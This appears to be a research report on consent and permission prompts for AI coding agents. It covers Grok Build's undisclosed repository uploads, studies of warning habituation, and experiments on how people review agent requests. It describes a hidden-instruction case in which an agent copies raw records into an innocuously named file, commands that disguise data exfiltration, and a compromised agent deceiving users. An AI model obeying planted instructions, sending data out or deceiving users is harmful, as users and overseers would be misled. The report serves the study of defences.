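Debugging is a possible reason for the uploads. According to wetlink's logs, Grok Build took snapshots before and after each turn, which could help an engineer reproduce a failure. Gergely doubts that a project's history or its password files would help. By the time of the reports in mid-July, xAI hadn't explained why it needed whole repositories or why it collected them by default.

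The company also announced that it had turned off default retention for all Grok Build users from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised that earlier uploads would be "completely and utterly deleted". On 14 July, cereblab described the deletion as "not yet confirmed complete". TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that no independent audit had confirmed it, and Axios noted that customers had no clear way to check. None of the later material on Grok Build, including xAI's release notes up to November, reports a confirmation. xAI may have deleted the data, but outsiders have only the company's statements to rely on.

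On 15 July, xAI published the source code of the program that runs on users' machines. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, including a function for uploading session data that had been changed to always return an error. Publication is an improvement because outsiders can now inspect how the program chooses files and asks for approval. However, *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026) points out that the public history does not include the version cereblab tested and that the code on xAI's servers remains closed, so the release can't resolve what happened earlier. The official 0.2.102 program also reported a code version that was missing from the public repository, so a user who reads the source cannot be sure that it matches the program they downloaded.

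### What a careful reader could have learned

cereblab found no description of the repository upload in the installation script or the quickstart guide. The researcher did not search all of xAI's documentation and acknowledged that a description might exist elsewhere. Other documents from the period make that less likely. xAI's guide for enterprise customers, which survives in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/enterprise.md* (2026), traces a session's data through six phases, from the user's prompt to the end of the session. None of them is a copy of the repository going to storage.

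The same guide lists the network addresses that Grok Build uses, so that a company can decide which to allow. It describes Google's storage address as a fallback for downloading the program. In the 3 GB test, whose log is lost, cereblab saw repository data going to that address. In the 12 GB test, the data went to the address listed for model requests and settings, which the agent needs to work. An administrator who followed the guide would have allowed the upload without knowing about it, and could not have blocked the address used in the 12 GB test without disabling the agent.

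xAI's release notes for version 0.2.93 mention a change to the Esc key and a fix for a crash caused by the program's telemetry, but not the repository upload, so reading them would not have alerted users to it. TNW also quotes xAI's marketing as promising "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", but does not identify where the company published this. If xAI did make that claim, careful readers would have been misled, in addition to not being told about the upload.

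xAI's best defence is its privacy policy, which disclosed in general terms that xAI used consumers' data to improve its models and offered an opt-out, as cereblab concedes. The policy explains why xAI uses data, but users also need to know which data. Someone who accepts that xAI may learn from her conversations with an agent has not agreed to hand over every tracked file in a client's project, with its history. A reasonable user would want to know about that upload before starting the program.

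The analysis did not establish that xAI trained on the repositories or that any employee looked at them. It also did not test every type of account or check whether files that git was set to ignore were sent. These questions matter less for consent than for how much harm the uploads did. For owners who did not know about the upload, it was exfiltration even if nobody at xAI opened the archives.

Better attention or understanding would not have been enough in this case. A developer who had read the installation script, the quickstart guide and every prompt, and who knew that a cloud agent sends the files it opens, would have wrongly expected an agent that opened no files to send none. Knowing how such tools generally work would have made this mistake more likely. People discovered the upload by intercepting the program's traffic or reading its logs, and consent can't reasonably depend on users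 doing either. xAI can't argue that users neglected a fair opportunity to learn about the upload unless it can point to a place where it told them.

xAI later began to ask. Its security FAQ describes a screen on which xAI requests permission to retain data "to improve the product and model", and Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) dates that addition to the FAQ to 28 July. A user who sees the screen can at least refuse retention. To make an informed choice about the kind of upload that cereblab recorded, she would also need to know whether the data included only the files the agent had opened or the whole repository.

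## What earlier research on warnings and app permissions found

Even if xAI had described the repository upload on a screen before the first session, users would have had to read and understand the description. Long before coding agents existed, researchers studied how often people read and understand such messages, mainly phone permissions, licence agreements and browser warnings. Many people ignored them, but some warnings worked well, and one redesign made people much safer even though they learned very little from it.

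### Android's installation screen

Older Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues reported two studies of this screen in *Android Permissions* (2012). In the first, they asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their last download, and only 17.5% mentioned permissions. People may overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people included in the count, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the page listed them, and ten did not know about the list. Two people in the last group thought the page contained legal terms.

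With a sample of only 24, the true share of people who looked could be between 5% and 37%. The survey found nearly the same share with different people and a different method, which makes the figure more credible. Three of the ten who knew about the list but did not look said they used to read it.

The survey also asked each of 302 respondents three quiz questions about what a permission allowed, and eight people got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea of a permission but were wrong about how far it went. One permission let an app place phone calls, and its label appeared under the larger heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls. The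 permission most relevant to data leaving a machine was "Full Internet access", and only 41% of those asked about it recognised that the app could send information to its own server.

People who said they had looked at permissions averaged only 30% on the quiz, compared with 19% for the others. Some of that difference may reflect what they already knew.

A minority did use the screen as Google intended. One in five laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. cereblab's analysis of Grok Build later gave its users a similar warning, though only after many uploads had happened. A reviewer who can warn everyone about what a program always does still cannot tell one user whether to approve a particular command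 in her own folder.

Attention to permissions had not improved four years later. *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020) cites a study by Rajivan and colleagues in which 13% of participants clicked to view an app's permissions. According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), Google has since removed the permission screen shown at installation, and Android now asks users for permission when an app requests sensitive data.

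### One approval and many later uses

A prompt that appears while someone is using an app gives them a clue about why the app is requesting the data. But the app may keep using the permission when the person is doing something else. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often this happens. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. In 75% of these requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. One participant was playing Solitaire while Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, a scan that can reveal a phone's location.

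At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they would have blocked 35% of the 423 they saw. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data. Participants would have blocked 43% of the requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% from apps they could see.

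These answers are better evidence of surprise than of what people would actually block. Saying "I would have prevented that" had no consequences for participants, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have misjudged what an app needed to work.

The results make it hard to choose when to ask for permission. Apps obtained sensitive data about 5,100 times per user per day, or once every 17 seconds, so a phone could not reasonably ask each time. Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected asking only on the first request, because a user may approve a request that makes sense and later be surprised when the app uses the same access in other situations. A coding agent's standing rules have this weakness too, since a rule that allows `npm test` still applies after a colleague rewrites the tests.

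Wijesekera and colleagues recommend adding an explanation to the prompt. They cite a study by Tan and colleagues in which iPhone users were significantly more likely to grant a request if it included a developer's explanation. However, a higher approval rate doesn't show that people understood more, and the explanations came from the developers who wanted the permission.

### Learned acceptance

People can also accept a dialog they have never seen before out of habit. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), a field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although social psychology would predict that polite requests increase agreement. Users accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence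 agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that users had probably learned to accept anything that looked like a licence agreement, because they constantly had to accept such agreements before they could continue.

Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, cites a study in which more than half of users took less than eight seconds on a notice, too little time to read all of it. He also examined records of about 2,500 people installing consumer software. They spent a median of six seconds on a licence that would have taken at least two minutes to read. Users may skip the text out of habit, but Sauro offers a simpler explanation, that reading is pointless when the only alternative to accepting is not using the software. Response times alone can't show which explanation is right. Either could apply to a folder-trust dialog, which users have to accept if they want the agent's help.

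Each new prompt may also make others less effective. Böhme (2011) argued in *The security cost of cheap user interaction* that an unnecessary prompt uses up attention that other prompts need. The company that adds the prompt doesn't bear all the harm, because the next warning a person ignores may come from someone else's program. This argument supports OpenAI's worry about overlapping questions from several tools.

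### Does changing a warning keep people's attention?

Many early studies inferred habituation from people ignoring warnings. A group at Brigham Young University measured it more directly. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) used fMRI and found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as people saw the same warning repeatedly, but fell less when the warning's appearance changed each time. In *Your Memory is Working Against You*, Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern using eye tracking.

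Both experiments took place in a single session, with far more warnings than people normally see in that time. The group therefore repeated the work over a five-day week. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that attention still declined and that changing the warning still helped on the fifth day. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline. The changes the group tested were a symbol, a red background, and two animations that made the warning shake or grow.

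Because people can look at a warning without acting on it, the 2018 paper also includes a three-week field experiment. Participants saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. They heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings changed appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), slight changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

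This is good evidence that visual novelty slows habituation for a few weeks. It is unknown whether the benefit lasts for years, or whether people would tolerate shaking prompts while working. The experiments also did not test whether participants who kept looking at the warnings understood them better.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013, many security experts thought that ordinary users ignored almost every warning, but most of their evidence came from laboratories. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) instead recorded how Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics responded to 25.4 million real warnings. The table shows how often they dismissed a warning and continued to the site. A certificate warning appears when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a mistake.

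| Type of warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site with malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site (built to trick users, for example into giving up passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored certificate warnings much more often, partly because browsers have since changed and partly because the laboratory setting affected how participants behaved. In one study, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

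Akhawe and Felt think the appearance of the two certificate warnings probably contributed to the difference between the browsers, but doubt that it was the only or main cause. Chrome did not let users continue to some important sites, so its figures left out those warnings, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so someone who often used one badly configured site would have counted once in Firefox and many times in Chrome.

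Repeated warnings in Chrome may also have worn down people's attention. Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error more often than the others, and faster. About half of the people who continued past it did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt consider this a sign of warning fatigue. The users weren't necessarily wrong to continue, since many may have recognised a harmless error they had seen before.

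The data also bear on Imms's defence of short dialogs. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". A company that puts an important fact behind a link should therefore expect almost nobody to see it. Chrome described the error in the warning's main text, and the rate at which users continued ranged from 57% to 82%, depending on the type of error. In Firefox, which described the error only in a second dialog, the type made little difference. This suggests that some people read a specific detail when the main warning shows it, although the most common errors may also have been the most familiar.

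### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe the redesign in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted people to understand the warning or, if that failed, at least to make the safe choice. They replaced the technical wording with "Your connection is not private" and a sentence explaining that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design" because the layout shows which choice the designers recommend, even to people who do not read the text.

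To test understanding, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let malicious software onto the computer or let a hacker read the email. The second answer was correct. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% chose it, and with the new text 49.2% did, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Another question asked what information would be at risk on a bank's website. Only 18% gave the intended answer, bank statements, with either text. Most people thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computers. So people can overestimate as well as underestimate what a security decision exposes.

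Behaviour changed much more. In a month-long field experiment in 2014, people turned back at 30.9% of the old warnings. The new text raised this to 32.1% in the old layout and 58.3% in the new one. When Google released the redesign to the public, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty was probably not the only cause.

Felt and colleagues had protected people without informing them. This is a reasonable compromise for a browser warning, because turning back is the cautious choice for everyone and usually means missing no more than a web page. The designers could recommend it without knowing anything about a particular user.

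A coding agent's provider usually can't make a recommendation of this kind about a user's files. Sending the provider a folder of homework may be fine for a student, but sending a folder of client records may be a serious breach for a lawyer. A layout that pushed both users towards refusing would deprive the student of useful help, and might keep the lawyer safe without the lawyer knowing why. If it pushed both towards accepting, neither would have made an informed choice. Users need the information itself, which the Chrome redesign failed to convey.

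The developers of several coding agents steer users towards "yes" by highlighting that answer. The Chrome experiment suggests that such design choices can matter a great deal, but it changed several parts of the layout at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting. Designers also can't rely on intuition, since the Chrome team expected a yellow background to help and it worked worse than grey.

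*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports more recent evidence of steering, from a field experiment that randomised the cookie banners people saw. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards the options that were easier to reach. Without this manipulation, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Akhawe and Felt had doubted that extra clicks deterred people much, because about 85% of those who opened Firefox's final certificate dialog confirmed it. The results may differ because someone who has decided to visit a particular site will click several times to get there, while few people care enough about cookies to make the effort.

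### What carries over to coding agents

An Android permission named a fixed resource, such as the contact list, in the same words for every user, so researchers could write a quiz with correct answers. Even so, Felt and colleagues misunderstood the camera permission. They found after designing their quiz that any app could view and edit a user's photos without permission. A coding agent's command is harder to explain in advance, because the model chooses it during the task.

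In other respects, a per-action prompt should be easier to understand than Android's old screen. It appears during a task the user just requested, and many users of coding agents are developers. Context helped in Wijesekera and colleagues' study, where participants correctly guessed what an app was accessing 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was in the background. The older research doesn't show whether these advantages outweigh the difficulty of judging a command. Finding out requires experiments with agents' own prompts.

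Technical skill may not make people more cautious, either. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers only assumed that Linux users were more skilled. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect developers to examine prompts more carefully than other people.

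The browser results are too encouraging to apply directly to per-action prompts. Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and malware warnings in Firefox and Chrome were almost always right. A coding agent can ask for approval several times in a few minutes, usually for something harmless, so the habituation studies are a closer match.

The command in the prompt changes each time, which may help users keep paying attention, but the rest of the prompt usually looks the same. In their 2018 review of earlier work, Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A user who has approved twenty test commands could likewise miss a different one.

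Folder-trust dialogs appear less often, so users are less likely to become habituated to any one of them, but they may respond to a new dialog as they did to similar ones. In a study by Sunshine and colleagues, also described in that review, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. Many developers had been answering VS Code's folder-trust dialog for years before they saw a similar one in Claude Code. Folder-trust dialogs resemble licence agreements less closely because their text is much shorter, but users have to accept either one to continue. None of these studies tested a folder-trust dialog. A direct test could compare the first answers of people who had used VS Code for years with those of people who had never seen its dialog.

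## Controlled experiments on how people review agents' requests

In 2026, several researchers ran experiments with agents' own requests. They usually gave people a series of requests, including some that they ought to refuse, and counted the refusals. The detection rate, the share of dangerous requests that people refused, was about 14% in the largest experiment and about 60% in a smaller one. The two experiments differed in so many ways that neither figure shows how well people review agents' requests in general.

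### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

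Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Claude Code's automated review, auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, auto mode and the tester both stopped 137 commands (937 minus 800), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

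| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 6 of the 116 it allowed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less dangerous to people. Anthropic does not list the commands or say how many different ones there were, so a few confusing commands shown to many testers could account for most of the 110 that both allowed.

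Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue and habituation would both produce such a decline, and the experiment can't separate them. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two percentages come from different people. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose at random when to substitute the dangerous command. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment or how many testers were in each group.

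*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, found a similar trend over a longer period. Reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. However, the study was observational, and some reviewers may have learned which agents they could trust.

In Anthropic's experiment, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command even near the start, before many prompts could have tired them. If detection had stayed at that early level, the overall rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the approvals therefore need an explanation other than fatigue. Earlier work may have given testers a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Some may have recognised the danger but approved the command anyway because nothing of theirs was at risk.

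### How far the result carries

The experiment may not show how people review requests in ordinary use. The testers did not own the code, and they may have assumed that any damage would stay inside the test environment. Like participants in the older laboratory studies of browser warnings, they may also have approved prompts just to finish the task. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made some testers more careful than they would be at home. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either for agents' prompts.

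It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its article but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A developer who approves a command to delete a home directory probably hasn't read it, whereas someone who tests software without writing it might read the command carefully and still not know what it does.

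Showing each person one dangerous prompt resembles ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare and people do not expect them. But it leaves open whether about one tester in seven is careful nearly all the time or everyone is careful about one time in seven. If some people are reliably careful, a company could find them and have them supervise its agents, but if nobody is, choosing different reviewers will not help.

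Anthropic did not publish how many safe commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment. Someone who refused every command would have a perfect detection rate, and someone who refused one in seven at random would match the testers' rate. The testers probably did better than chance early on, since Claude Code's users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. After fifty prompts, however, the testers caught the dangerous command only 5% of the time, which is barely more than 3%. The comparison is rough because the people and the work differed, but it suggests that by then the testers could barely tell the dangerous command from the safe ones.

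Anthropic had an interest in the result, since the same article announced that auto mode would become the default. It also designed the test, and because its classifier is built to block destructive and irreversible actions, using "clearly dangerous" commands may have favored the classifier. The 89% is not a general rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in production traffic. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, but *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on artificial cases with no human comparison group, so it can't confirm Anthropic's result.

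These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap between testers and auto mode, but weaker reasons to doubt that it was large, because auto mode stopped more than six times as many commands as the testers did. Willison, who has often criticised the security of coding agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make the agents safe. He also pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

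The experiment measured whether testers refused the command, but not whether they understood it. Nobody asked them what it would have done or why they answered as they did. Testers may have correctly refused the command despite misunderstanding it, or approved it despite fully understanding it.

### An everyday assistant that goes too far

Ting Yan studied people with much less technical experience. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 U.S. residents from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar entries and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested ("overreach"). They included buying travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work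 timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages. The screen described every action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and showed the tool's technical name only if people opened an extra panel.

Yan compared three designs. In the per-action group, 34 people approved or refused each of the 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

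In the automated screening group, a model had decided in advance which actions needed a person's approval. It let eight through and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the 44 participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach. That figure reflects the participants' decisions rather than the model's ability to detect overreach, because the model flagged every case and, unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, could not block any itself. Both of Yan's groups had to answer the same seven questions about overreach, so the gap of about six points between them may be due to chance.

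The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information), they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions, or about 40%.

The rules protected people poorly, mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

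| Overreach approved by participants who saw a prompt | Per-action prompts | Automated screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The last column leaves out people who had already answered "never", who were probably the most cautious. Leaving them out could make the rest look careless, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if participants had refused all 46 actions that their "never" and "allow" rules decided, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Yan's data can't show why, but people may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules.

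Participants' earlier opinions did not reliably predict what they did either. Before the task, Yan asked all participants how they would want an assistant to handle several similar actions. People in the standing-rules group later saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They might have changed their minds after seeing the particular case, or not thought about it much.

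Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, because Yan classified the actions by whether the assigned task required them, not by whether the participant wanted them. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group refused 68% of the overreach. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the command was meant to be one that nobody should approve.

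The requests to read private data are the most relevant to the question of files leaving a computer. Yan's wording made clear what the assistant would read, and about a third of the per-action group agreed. The wording left out that a company running the assistant's model might receive or keep the text, so a person could understand the whole prompt and still not know where her messages would go.

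Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control. They also rated how clearly they understood what each decision allowed, and neither rating differed reliably between the standing-rules group and the others. With a group this small, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, people who let through about 60% of the overreach did not report feeling noticeably less in control than people who let through 40%. Asking users whether they feel in control could therefore miss a large difference in how well a permission system protects them.

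Yan, the study's only author, registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The program at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which had too few. Among the original participants alone, the standing-rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group, similar to the 20-point gap in the full sample. The gap between standing rules and automated screening is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The setting is a more serious limit than the recruitment, since no real money or messages were at stake and the session lasted about eleven minutes.

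### When the prompt omits what matters

Users cannot judge some requests from the permission prompt alone. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice records into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The prompt shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the agent copied raw records into the file several steps earlier.

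*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests of this kind along with some whose danger was visible in the action itself. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious requests. One group saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and scored 57.1% on comprehension. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests and scored 76.7%. A third group saw the same facts as the second, but with the action's combined effect stated in one place, and approved 24.2%. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

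The information that a prompt leaves out can therefore matter a lot. Participants with the conventional prompt could not see the restriction that the agent was about to break, so their approvals are poor evidence of inattention. Participants with the log still approved 87.5% of safe requests, compared with 91.7% with the conventional prompt, so the improvement didn't come just from refusing more of everything. But reading the extra material raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. Few people would review prompts that slowly all day, since fifty would take about 32 minutes instead of 14.

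The experiment had only 20 unpaid volunteers per interface, recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. But it is the only one of the three that scored participants' comprehension instead of relying on their own ratings.

People can also overlook information that is in front of them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or block a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game isn't a controlled experiment, but it recorded 409,000 decisions. The most frequently missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which players approved 64.7% of the time. The name suggests a routine check of the project, but the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the command would also send the results to an outside address.

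The game included two more commands that hid an attack behind a familiar script name. Across all three such commands, players missed the attack 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of a similar kind. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the disk, but about a third of the commands that sent data out, ran untrusted code or read credentials. If this pattern holds outside the game, an experiment with obviously destructive commands would overestimate how well people notice commands that send data out. Anthropic's article does not break down its results by type of danger.

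### Why the detection rates differ

The table puts the per-action prompts in these tests side by side. For Hossain and colleagues, it uses the conventional prompt.

| Test | Unsafe requests | What people saw | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A command during coding work | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A short description of the action | 45% |
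| Yan | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% of commands | A command and the agent's log, in a timed game | About 66% |

How often unsafe requests appeared probably explains much of the difference. Yan's participants saw overreach in more than a third of the actions, so they had reason to stay alert. Players of the game knew they were supposed to catch threats, and they caught about two thirds of them despite technical commands and time pressure. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among what may have been dozens of harmless ones.

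Alert people also refuse more safe requests. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears old build files. A developer who refused that many safe commands at work would soon stop using the agent or turn off the prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future experiments vary how often violations occur.

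Plain language probably helped Yan's participants too. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easy to understand, whereas a shell command may mean nothing to someone who doesn't write software. But a clear description helps only if the danger lies in the action it describes, and "Send `report.csv` to the auditor" leaves out the reason to refuse.

The number of prompts is a weaker explanation. Yan's participants answered at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50. But even testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it only about 17% of the time, far below 60%. Anthropic does not define "early", but unless it covers a large part of the session, something other than fatigue must account for most of the gap.

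The participants also differed, since Yan excluded people who worked in the software industry and Anthropic recruited testers for coding work. The two groups reviewed different requests, so comparing them does not show that technical people are worse reviewers. Yan's participants also imagined that the bank account and messages were their own, which may have given them more reason to refuse than testers had in someone else's project. Other evidence suggests that expertise offers limited protection. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them, and that experts did worse in some scenarios, though the study was not about permission prompts.

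None of these tests varied one factor while holding the others constant, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Anthropic's experiment most closely matches a developer using a coding agent, because the prompts came up during coding work and the danger was rare. Yan's is a better guide to whether people will refuse a clearly described request they have reason to question.

### Folder-trust dialogs

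No published controlled experiment appears to have tested how users respond to a folder-trust dialog, or whether its wording affects what they understand or decide. The experiments above all concern requests for single actions.

Microsoft's user studies for VS Code come closest to such an experiment. They tested whether people noticed that the editor was restricted and could get back to work, though Dias gives no figures for them. They did not establish whether people who later saw the large dialog knew what they were allowing. The argument over that dialog in early 2026 produced no measurements either. One critic quoted by Visual Studio Magazine thought that its sentence about automatically executing files read like boilerplate.

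The results for per-action prompts are hard to apply to a dialog that appears once per folder. Refusing one command is also less disruptive than refusing to trust the folder, because the agent can try something else. And "yes" is usually a reasonable answer to whether a folder is safe, so counting refusals would show little about whether users understood the question.

Researchers could run a better test using the differences between coding agents' existing dialogs. They could randomly assign people to see one of the dialogs, let them answer it, and then ask what they had allowed. They would need to ask whether a helper program could now start by itself, which some of the dialogs mention, as well as which files might leave the computer, who would receive them and how long the recipient could keep them. Adding a version that states those facts would show whether knowing them changes people's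 answers.

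## What usage records and reported failures show

In the experiments, researchers planted the dangerous requests, so they knew which ones they were. Records of ordinary use come from people working on projects they care about, but nobody has marked the dangerous requests in them. A company can therefore count how many requests its users approved, but not how many of those they should have refused.

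### How often users approve

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. Refusals apparently fell from about 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the model may have improved and proposed fewer commands worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't explain the change or say which users or kinds of prompt each figure covers, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

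Both figures leave out everything the agent did without asking. If a user approves a command and chooses "don't ask again", that counts as one approval, however many times the agent later runs the command. Sessions in bypass mode add almost nothing to either figure. Reading files in the working folder adds nothing because it needs no approval, so we can learn very little from the approval rate about which files Claude Code sent to Anthropic. Anthropic also does not appear to have published how often people accept the folder-trust dialog.

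Comparable figures for other agents are scarce. According to Cursor's *Agent sandboxing*, users stop inspecting approvals carefully as requests accumulate, especially when they run several agents at once, but Cursor gives no approval rate. OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues give one only for Codex's automated reviewer. In a snapshot they call illustrative, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside its sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (99.0%), so 99.93% of all actions went ahead. A company can therefore change its approval rate by changing which actions need approval, so comparisons between agents are unreliable.

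### Why an approval rate cannot show inattention

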